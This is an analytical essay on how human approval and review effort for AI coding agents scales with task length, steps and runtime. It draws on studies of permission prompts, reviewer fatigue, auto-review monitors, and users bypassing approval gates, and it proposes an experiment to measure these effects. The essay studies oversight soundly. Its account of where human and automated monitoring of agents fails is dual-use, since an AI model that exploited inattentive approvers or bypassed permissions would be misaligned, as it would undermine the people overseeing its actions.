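Human-equivalent hours stay the same when the model changes, but that helps predict approval costs only if the reviewer's effort grows with those hours. Reviewers answer prompts, read what the agent has produced and sometimes check how a run is going. Their effort could therefore depend on the number of requests, the amount of work they have to understand, or how long the agent runs.

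If the number of requests, the amount of work and the time that passes all double, all three explanations predict twice the effort, so an ordinary comparison of short and long tasks can't show which is right. Their predictions differ only when one quantity changes without the others. The table applies them to the invented run, which needed 12 minutes of attention.

| Change to the run | Effort depends on requests | Effort depends on work | Effort depends on time |
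|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, work and runtime all double | 24 min | 24 min | 24 min |
| Work and runtime double, but the user allows common commands for the whole session, so requests stay at 24 | 12 min | 24 min | 24 min |
| Requests and work double, but a faster model keeps runtime at 30 minutes | 24 min | 24 min | 12 min |
| Retries double requests and runtime, but there is no more finished work to understand | 24 min | 12 min | 24 min |

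The second row is realistic. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session, so one approval can replace dozens.

### How often agents ask, and how often people agree

The best counts of requests come from the companies that make the agents. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions that Codex took inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, where Codex can work without permission. The other 720, or 7.2%, would each have interrupted the user in manual approval mode. At that rate, the invented run would trigger about nine requests instead of 24, and reviewing them would take just over four minutes.

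OpenAI had a second agent review the 720 requests instead. It approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, so only three cases needed a person. That is about one case for every 28 runs of the same length as the hypothetical run, although Trębacz and colleagues note that the ratios depend on the kind of work and the sandbox settings.

People also approve nearly every request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and the company's August figure was 97%. These rates don't prove that people are careless. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer still approves 99% of them, only one percentage point less than someone who approves every request without reading it.

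Surveys provide more direct evidence. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 64% of 203 developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

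Some approval requests give people little to review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. A reviewer can answer in two seconds or spend ten minutes reading the script. Time per request may look constant because people don't open the files.

### Why later requests get less attention

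Anthropic tested how well people review permission prompts by hiring 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the commands, blocked 89% of the same commands regardless of session length.

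The testers had no project of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, fatigue would explain only part of the decline.

When reviewers become less attentive, the time they spend understates the effort that careful approval requires. Suppose a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each of the first 50 requests and 10 seconds on each of the next 50. The first batch takes 25 minutes and the second just over eight, so doubling the number of requests adds only a third to the recorded review time, and the exponent *p* is about 0.4. But if each batch contains one dangerous command, and the reviewer has a 17% chance of catching it in the first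 batch and a 5% chance in the second, the average review time per dangerous command caught rises from 147 minutes in the first batch to 167 in the second.

A similar decline can happen over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents on GitHub. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviewing period to 36.8% in the second. Comments on the code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The median size of the pull requests hardly changed, so having less code to review doesn't explain the drop.

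Approval rates for the agents' changes may have risen because the agents improved, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They think habit is a better explanation, because reviewers whose approval rates rose also tended to comment less. But people have less to say about a change they approve than about one they reject, so the drop in comments is weaker evidence of habit than it seems. The reviewers probably weren't becoming more lenient in general, because approval rates for human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the same months.

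The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review more than tripled, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, while reviewers seemed to be putting in less effort. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly warns against treating repeated approval of agents' requests as growing trust, because people may approve out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

Checking less can be the right response to a reliable agent. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. If a piece of work contains a defect, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

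$$1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$$

where *κ* is the average time it takes to find. In Lijo's example, *κ* is five minutes and a missed defect costs ten hours to deal with later. A reviewer who believes that an error-prone model is ten times as reliable as it really is saves about 12 minutes per task, but the extra missed defects turn this into an overall loss of 33.5 minutes.

Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked short briefs against company filings. When Lijo gave it an error rate ten times lower than the true one, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. It let none through when Lijo gave it the true rate. This shows that review time can fall because checking has got worse, though it doesn't show how people would behave.

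### When the request is to approve a day's work

An agent may also need permission to send a finished report, which takes much longer to review than a command. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of review on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a model's version, or 27% as long. At median wages, the review cost $86 and the work $361.

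They then calculated how long a task takes if an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough:

$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

*M* is the model's working time, *R* is the review time, *H* is the time the expert needs without AI, and *w* is how often graders preferred the model's version to a human expert's. For GPT-5, *M* was about 4.5 minutes, *R* was 109 minutes, *H* was 404 minutes and *w* was 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. The model alone was 90 times as fast as the expert, but the expert working with it was only 1.12 times as fast as without it. With GPT-4o, whose version graders preferred 12.5% of the time, the expert would have been faster without AI.

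With a better model, review would take up most of the time. If *w* were 90%, the task would take 154 minutes, 71% of it spent on review. Lijo points out that even if the expert never had to redo anything, the work would go only 3.6 times as fast.

These figures probably make the model look less useful than it was. The formula assumes that the expert redoes every task on which graders didn't prefer the model's version, but graders most often rated GPT-5's losing work "acceptable but subpar". The 109 minutes come from graders who were new to the task and had more than one version to compare. A manager who had assigned the task would probably need less time.

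The 27% is a ratio of two averages, so it doesn't show whether review time grows in proportion to the work. If it did, checking the result of the invented four-hour task would take 65 minutes, more than five times as long as answering its 24 prompts. Lijo's model gives a reason to expect rough proportionality. The checking time that minimises the total cost is

$$V = \kappa \ln\frac{q\,(c - R_d)}{\kappa}$$

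where *q* is the share of drafts with a defect, *c* is the cost of missing one and *R<sub>d</sub>* is the time needed to repair one that the reviewer finds. If a tenth of drafts have a defect and a repair takes ten minutes, the best checking time in Lijo's example is about 12 minutes.

Suppose the draft is twice as long and takes twice as long to search. If each half has a 10% chance of containing a defect, 19% of the longer drafts have at least one, and the best checking time doubles to 24 minutes. If only 10% of the longer drafts have a defect, the best checking time rises to 18 minutes. In that case, effort should grow more slowly than the work because the longer draft is no more likely to contain a defect.

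Real reviewers may run out of time before they reach either figure. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce, and 55% had difficulty reviewing changes that were large or spanned several files. Recorded review time could therefore level off as tasks get bigger, as it can for repeated prompts, because people stop checking everything.

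Developers can avoid some of this effort by giving agents less to do at once. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, who described splitting tasks into small pieces that they could test separately. This creates more reviews but makes each one easier, so counting requests would be a misleading measure of the reviewer's effort.

### Fewer interventions, each taking longer

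Counting requests can also exaggerate how much effort a better agent saves, because the interventions it still needs may each take longer, as Thomas Kwa of METR argued in January 2026. This could easily happen if better agents stop making simple mistakes first. Suppose an agent's work on a task needs six small corrections that take a minute each and four design fixes that take ten minutes each, for a total of 46 minutes. A new model that avoids all six small mistakes needs 60% fewer interventions but still takes 40 minutes of the reviewer's time, only 13% less than before.

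Kwa was giving a judgement rather than reporting measurements, and the opposite is also possible, since a better agent might explain its problems more clearly. Testing the argument requires both the number of interventions and their length, and Anthropic has published only the number. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among its staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. Total effort per session would still have stayed the same if the average intervention had become 64% longer.

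### Do people check on agents at intervals?

Studies of developers show little sign that they check a running agent every few minutes regardless of what it is doing, as they would if elapsed time drove their effort.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* rarely monitored agents in real time and talked mostly about reviewing the results afterwards. They used mid-2025 agents, often on small tasks that finished quickly, and 12 of them worked at the same company as the researchers.

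Developers mostly want agents to check in when something important happens. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, of whom 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected occurred. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical code, and 57% wanted a check-in when instructions were ambiguous.

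Time does matter when a run takes longer than expected. Some of the 17 interviewees treated an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions by Claude Code users, Claude attributed 17% to the agent being slow, hanging or excessive. But a two-hour run that everyone expects to take two hours might get no more attention than a one-hour run, so this evidence doesn't show that reviewers do a fixed amount of checking per minute.

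People who watch the entire run are an exception, because they spend a minute of attention for every minute the agent works. Some may do this because they don't know when to look. Zhou and colleagues interviewed eight people before building their model, and six said they were unsure when to check on an agent even when they could take control of it. Gated cost doesn't include time spent watching, though.

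Software can take over some of this routine checking. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes a developer who assigned agents to notice when another agent was stuck and help it. Even with an AI monitor, the best interval between checks varies from run to run. In *Cadence* (2026), GPT-5.2 inspected the work of a coding agent based on GPT-5-mini at fixed intervals. Frequent inspections helped on tasks the agent had failed without a monitor, but less frequent ones were better on tasks it had solved alone.

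### When people switch the prompts off

Usage data can show how approval effort grows with task length only if people keep answering prompts, and many stop doing so. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

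Anthropic infers that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each action. But Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people learning to change the settings. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. The data come from one product used mainly for software, where people can test the results.

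Interruptions are also much rarer than approval requests can be. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports about four turns in a typical session. If 9% of turns end in an interruption, people interrupt about once every three sessions, compared with 24 approvals in the invented run alone. The rise in interruptions would therefore offset only a small part of the effort that people save by turning off prompts, unless each interruption takes a long time.

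People have other ways to avoid prompts besides approving everything automatically. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users within OpenAI allowed every command beginning with the word "python", which lets an agent run almost any code it writes.

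These choices can hide how the reviewer's effort changes with task length. Suppose a short task triggers 24 gates with prompts on, and a task twice as long triggers 48. If people switch prompts off for 20% of the short tasks and 60% of the long ones, both kinds average 19.2 gates. Judging by the averages, longer tasks would seem to need no extra approvals, even though the number doubles for everyone who still answers prompts.

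The same problem affects Anthropic's figures for human involvement, which fell from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Excluding sessions with approval prompts turned off wouldn't fully solve this, because people who keep the prompts on may be unusually cautious or work on riskier systems.

Differences between people matter. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much freedom they gave agents, while the type of activity explained 2.1%. Anthropic found that each instruction from a novice led to about five actions by Claude, compared with 12 for an expert. At those rates, a run of 120 actions would take 24 instructions from a novice or ten from an expert.

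Turning off permission prompts doesn't stop an agent from asking questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped to get approval or confirmation in 11% of cases, and to offer a choice between approaches in 35%. A study that counted only permission prompts would miss most of these requests, and the ones it missed may take more thought to answer.

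Newer usage data will be even harder to interpret, because auto mode is now the default and many users of Claude Code see few permission prompts. An experiment could avoid this problem by giving the same people tasks of different lengths, in random order and with the prompts always on. It would also need to include a few dangerous requests, as Anthropic's experiment did, to show whether a reviewer who spends less time per prompt has become more efficient or has stopped reading the prompts.

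## Which unit gives a growth curve that holds across tasks and models?

Even if an experiment showed that the attention approvals require is proportional to agent steps, a company that plans in human-equivalent hours still wouldn't know how fast that attention grows with hours. A task with twice the hours doesn't necessarily take twice the steps.

### Converting a curve from steps to hours

If attention cost *C* grows with steps *s*, and steps grow with hours *h*, then

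$$C = k\,s^{p} \quad\text{and}\quad s = a\,h^{q} \quad\text{give}\quad C = k\,a^{p}\,h^{pq}$$

If cost grows as steps to the power *p*, and steps grow as hours to the power *q*, then cost grows as hours to the power *pq*. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 1 and *q* is 0.7. Cost is then proportional to the number of steps, but doubling the hours raises both steps and cost by only 62%.

Requests in longer tasks may also take longer to judge. If the time per gate grows as hours to the power 0.5, another illustrative figure, the two effects together make total approval time grow as hours to the power 1.2. Doubling the hours then multiplies total approval time by 2.3. Doubling the steps multiplies it by 3.3, because a task needs 2.7 times the hours to reach twice the steps.

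If *q* differs between models, the cost curve can have the same exponent across models in steps or in hours, but not in both. Measuring *q* requires only step counts and human times for the same tasks, not approvals.

*OSWorld 2.0* implies a *q* of roughly 0.55 to 0.61. Its median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld benchmark, while the average run grew from about 30 steps to between 250 and 318, depending on the setup. The estimate is rough because the two benchmarks used different tasks and agents. Runs also had a limit of 500 steps, and the best agent completed only 20.6% of the tasks, so many of the step counts don't measure how much work a task needed.

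### A new constant or a new exponent

A new model can change the constant *k*, the exponent *p* or both. A change in *k* multiplies the approval cost of every task by the same factor, so a team can correct for it by running a few tasks with the new model. If *p* changes, the effect is different for long tasks and short ones.

The invented run needed 12 minutes of attention for a four-hour task. If a new model needs only six, a team might halve the attention it budgets for every task, setting aside 60 minutes for a 40-hour task instead of 120. That works if attention is still proportional to task hours. But if the new model's exponent is 1.3, the 40-hour task needs about 120 minutes, as it did with the old model. The team couldn't have discovered this by running only four-hour tasks, however many it ran.

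Current models differ enough that recalibration is necessary. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave seven models the same engineering tasks and counted each model turn as a step. The table shows its medians for four of the models, and what the attention rates would be if every run needed 12 minutes of review.

| Model | Steps | Clock time | Attention per step | Attention per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
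| GPT-6 Astra | 33 | 36 min | 22 s | 20 s |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 137 | 100 min | 5.3 s | 7.2 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 160 | 80 min | 4.5 s | 9 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 166 | 40 min | 4.3 s | 18 s |

If review time were budgeted per step using Gemini 3.8 Flash's figures, GPT-6 Astra's reviewer would get about a fifth of the time needed. A per-minute budget would be nearly right for that pair, but would give Qwen 3.8 Max's reviewer two and a half times the time needed. The real differences in review time could be smaller or larger, since a model that takes fewer steps may also reach fewer approval gates.

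Harnesses count steps differently, which can widen the gap between step counts and running time. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on open research problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran the longest but recorded the fewest steps, partly because of these counting differences.

Systems with similar success rates can also have different constants. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%.

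There is a theoretical reason to expect the exponent to be steadier than the constant. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) treats a task as a series of decisions, each of which takes a person a fixed average effort to specify, check and correct. In simulations where 30% of decisions needed human judgement, a more capable agent cut the effort per decision by 57%, but the exponent stayed at 1.00.

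However, this result assumes that effort per decision doesn't depend on task length. Liang lists several ways this assumption could fail. Automated tests could replace human checking, one high-level instruction could settle many smaller decisions, or an agent could learn what the person wants during the task. The exponent could also rise. For instance, Kwa argued that the interventions a better agent still needs take longer, which could raise the exponent if it happens mainly on long tasks. Even if Liang is right, effort is proportional to the number of decisions, so a curve in hours would still need a value for *q*.

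### The search for a constant failure rate

Researchers have already looked for a unit that gives the same simple curve for every agent, although they were studying failures rather than approvals. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of success on a task of length *t* is then

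$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where *h* is the 50% time horizon, which acts like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time.

The model uses only one number per agent, but Ord found that it fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, which uses two. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon. METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

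Ord abandoned the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This curve adds a second number, the shape *γ*:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\gamma}}$$

If *γ* is 1, the failure rate is constant, as before. If it is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values would mean for an agent or person with a four-hour horizon.

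| Shape *γ* | One-hour task | Four-hour task | 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant rate) | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| 0.6 (typical AI agent) | 74% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | 66% | 50% | 31% |

Ord also noted that the shape had hardly changed as models improved. Nearly all the progress came from longer horizons. If approval costs behave the same way, a team could keep its old exponent and measure only a new constant for each model.

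*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* instead explains the same data by proposing that longer tasks are harder because they are more likely to contain one especially difficult part. If so, success should fall with length at the same rate for every model, with a slope of about 1. The fitted slopes for 14 models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, while the models' overall ability varied far more.

If every part of a task is equally risky, retries and the gates they cause should be spread throughout the run. If most of the risk is in one part, the extra gates should cluster there, and a task could be twice as long without needing much more review.

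### Why comparing different tasks isn't enough

Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve like METR's can't show how the failure rate changes within a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Ord had raised this problem in a 2025 footnote.

Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The failure rate is constant within each group. An agent would succeed on 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks, whereas a single constant failure rate across all tasks would reduce success from 45% to 20%. The agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at four hours, so doubling the length reduces success mainly on the easy ones. Anyone who looked only at the averages would wrongly conclude that agents become more reliable as a task goes on.

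In METR's formula, *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Zhao showed that whenever *β* is 1 or less, some mixture of tasks with constant failure rates produces exactly METR's curve. Other mixtures, in which the failure rate rises within every task, produce it too. More data of the same kind can't show whether the failure rate within a task is constant or rising, because both kinds of mixture predict the same results.

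Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether an agent's failure rate rises during a task. If the rate is constant, the agent is as likely to succeed in both of two separate runs of a four-hour task as in one run of an eight-hour task. If the rate rises, the second half of the eight-hour task is riskier than a fresh four-hour run, so the agent is more likely to succeed in both shorter runs. This comparison assumes that tasks of both lengths have the same mix of difficulty and that the runs don't affect each other.

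Zhao applied the idea to METR's data. In the older release, the five strongest models all succeeded in pairs of runs more often than a constant or falling rate would allow. In the newer release, the same was true of nine of the ten strongest models in the main analysis, but of none of them when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. That restriction also left fewer tasks to analyse. No model showed clear evidence of a falling rate.

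Even a clear result could arise either because the failure rate rises within each task or because difficulty grows faster than human time. Zhao concludes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths, for example by stopping it at different points and running each version repeatedly.

### Counting steps instead of human minutes

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, varied task length directly and measured it in steps. Nine models, mostly older or small ones, worked on synthetic tasks such as keeping track of account balances. A constant success rate per step described the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and Mittal concluded that the failure rate rises.

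Those averages are weak evidence because they include the steps after an agent's first mistake, so accuracy can fall even when the failure rate is constant. If one mistake makes every later step wrong, an agent with a 5% chance of making its first mistake at each step is 95% accurate at step one and 60% accurate at step ten.

The results are more convincing on a task where agents had to follow a hidden chain, using a tool to discover each link. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with four links, and 87% of the time with eight. At a constant failure rate per link, it would have succeeded with 16 links about 76% of the time, but it did so only 13% of the time.

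This doesn't contradict Hamilton's finding, because Mittal used different tasks and agents, and the unit alone could reverse the result. If the failure rate per step is constant and steps grow as human hours to the power *q*, the chance of success follows a Weibull curve in human hours with shape *q*. When *q* is below 1, the failure rate per human hour falls as tasks get longer, even though the rate per step stays constant. The rough *q* from OSWorld, 0.55 to 0.61, is close to the shape of 0.6 that Hamilton found for agents, though this may be a coincidence, since the tasks were different.

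### From failure curves to cost curves

Mixing tasks can distort a growth curve in the same way. In a hypothetical company, software releases need ten minutes of approvals per human-equivalent hour and research projects need one minute. A one-hour release and a ten-hour research project therefore both take ten minutes of the reviewer's time. If most short tasks are releases and most long ones are research, approval time will seem to depend little on task length, although doubling the length of either kind of task doubles its approval time.

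The company could still use the curve to budget for next month if the mix of work stays the same, but not to decide whether to combine two releases into one long job. That decision depends on how approval costs change as a particular task gets longer, which the company can only measure by comparing shorter and longer versions of the same task.

Extrapolation is also risky. Ord reports that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. Two cost curves could similarly give close estimates for tasks of one to eight hours but very different budgets for a month-long project.

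### Two traps in fitting cost to steps

Every approval gate is also an agent step, so a good fit between approval cost and steps is partly automatic. If runs averaged 120 steps with a standard deviation of 60, and each step had a random one-in-five chance of needing approval, the number of steps would explain about 88% of the variation in the number of gates, even though the gates would have nothing to do with the content of the work.

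Retries make this worse. A run with 60 extra steps has more approval gates but also a greater measured length, so it stays close to the curve on a chart in steps. On a chart in human-equivalent hours, the same run looks like an outlier. The chart in steps seems more accurate only because it uses the run's step count, which nobody knows until the run is over. A fair comparison has to predict the approval cost of one run from the steps in another.

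The other problem is that approvals change the run. *L3M* (2026) provides the closest measurement of this effect. Claude Opus 5 attempted the same 37 tasks with and without a second model reviewing its shell commands. With review on, the agent replaced about 6% of the reviewed commands with safer tools and withdrew another 2%. The success rate didn't change significantly.

Successful attempts took an average of 53 model calls without review and 101 to 107 with it, including the reviewer's calls. They took 25 minutes without review and 28 to 30 with it. Measuring length in model calls would therefore make the tasks seem about twice as long, although the only change was the added review.

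Human reviewers can change a run even more. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* preferred to make justified deletions personally rather than leave them to the agent. This shortens the agent's run but adds to the person's work. A refusal can also lengthen a run, so the bias can go in either direction.

### A test that would decide

To find out which unit gives the most reliable curve, researchers would need to run the same tasks with and without gates, using several models and harnesses. One possible design is:

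1. Choose ten tasks that can end at natural stopping points, so that each has versions of about one, four and 16 human-equivalent hours. Time four skilled people on each full task and note when they reach each stopping point.
2. Run every version with four models in two harnesses. Do some runs without gates, in a sandbox, and some with a person answering every request.
3. Log tool calls, model calls, consequential actions and active runtime. For each gate, time the wait, the review and the return to other work separately.
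4. Fit attention cost against each unit for three of the models, taking step counts and runtimes from the runs without gates.
5. Predict the fourth model's costs and compare them with the real ones. Repeat this with each model left out in turn, then with each harness left out.

Researchers should score the predictions twice. The first, stricter score uses the constant and exponent from the other models. The second keeps that exponent but adjusts the constant using the new model's one-hour tasks, then predicts its 16-hour tasks. If a unit scores badly on the first but well on the second, its constant varies between models but its exponent is stable. If it scores badly on both, the exponent has probably changed.

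Suppose the other models needed six seconds of attention per step or three minutes per hour. The new model takes 120 steps on an eight-hour task, and its reviewer spends 15 minutes. The curve in steps predicts 12 minutes, 20% too low, and the curve in hours predicts 24, 60% too high. The curve in steps is more accurate on this task, but the curve in hours might be more accurate after the adjustment if reviewing the new model always takes about the same fraction of the time that curve predicts.

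How well each unit predicts delay needs to be scored separately, because delay depends so much on whether the reviewer is available. Researchers could randomly assign each gated run to a reviewer who waits at the screen or one who checks once an hour. A unit that predicts attention well might predict delay well in only one of these groups.

Live runs include the detours that approvals cause, but each reviewer answers different requests. A fixed script avoids that problem. In Yan's (2026) experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people supervised an agent through the same 18 actions. Those who had to approve every action spent 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per request. When a model handled eight of the actions, people spent 120 seconds on the other ten, or 12 seconds each.

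In that comparison, requests fell by 44%, but the time fell by only 16%. The ten requests included all seven actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, so they probably needed more thought. This suggests that a curve from one permission setting may not hold under another, so the test should use the same rules throughout. Replaying recorded runs to several reviewers would combine Yan's control over the requests with more realistic tasks.

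If an agent remembers earlier work, researchers need to clear its memory before each run. In *FastHarness* (2026), a robot folding clothes asked for review because of an unfamiliar situation 35 times in its first five attempts and 16 times in its last five. If researchers ran the short tasks first and let the agent keep its memory, the long tasks would seem to need less review than they do.

Much of the necessary logging already exists. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) records execution time, tool calls and output tokens for each task and model. Records of human attention are much rarer. *Leverage Laws* (2026) proposes dividing the human time an agent replaces by the human time it takes up, and points out that METR's time horizons measure only the time replaced.

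Timing skilled people on the tasks would probably take more time than reviewing the agents' runs. Four attempts at each of ten 16-hour tasks take 640 hours. Two gated runs for each combination of task version, model and harness would make 480 runs, which would take 168 hours to review at three minutes per human-equivalent hour.

If approval costs typically differ from the curve by a factor of two, the exponent for one model in one harness would be uncertain by about ±0.15, or more if runs of the same task tend to deviate together. That is precise enough to tell an exponent of 1 from 1.5, but not from 1.1. An exponent of 1.1 instead of 1 makes the predicted growth in cost from one-hour to 16-hour tasks about 32% larger, so a team with a tight review budget would need to measure more tasks or a wider range of task lengths.
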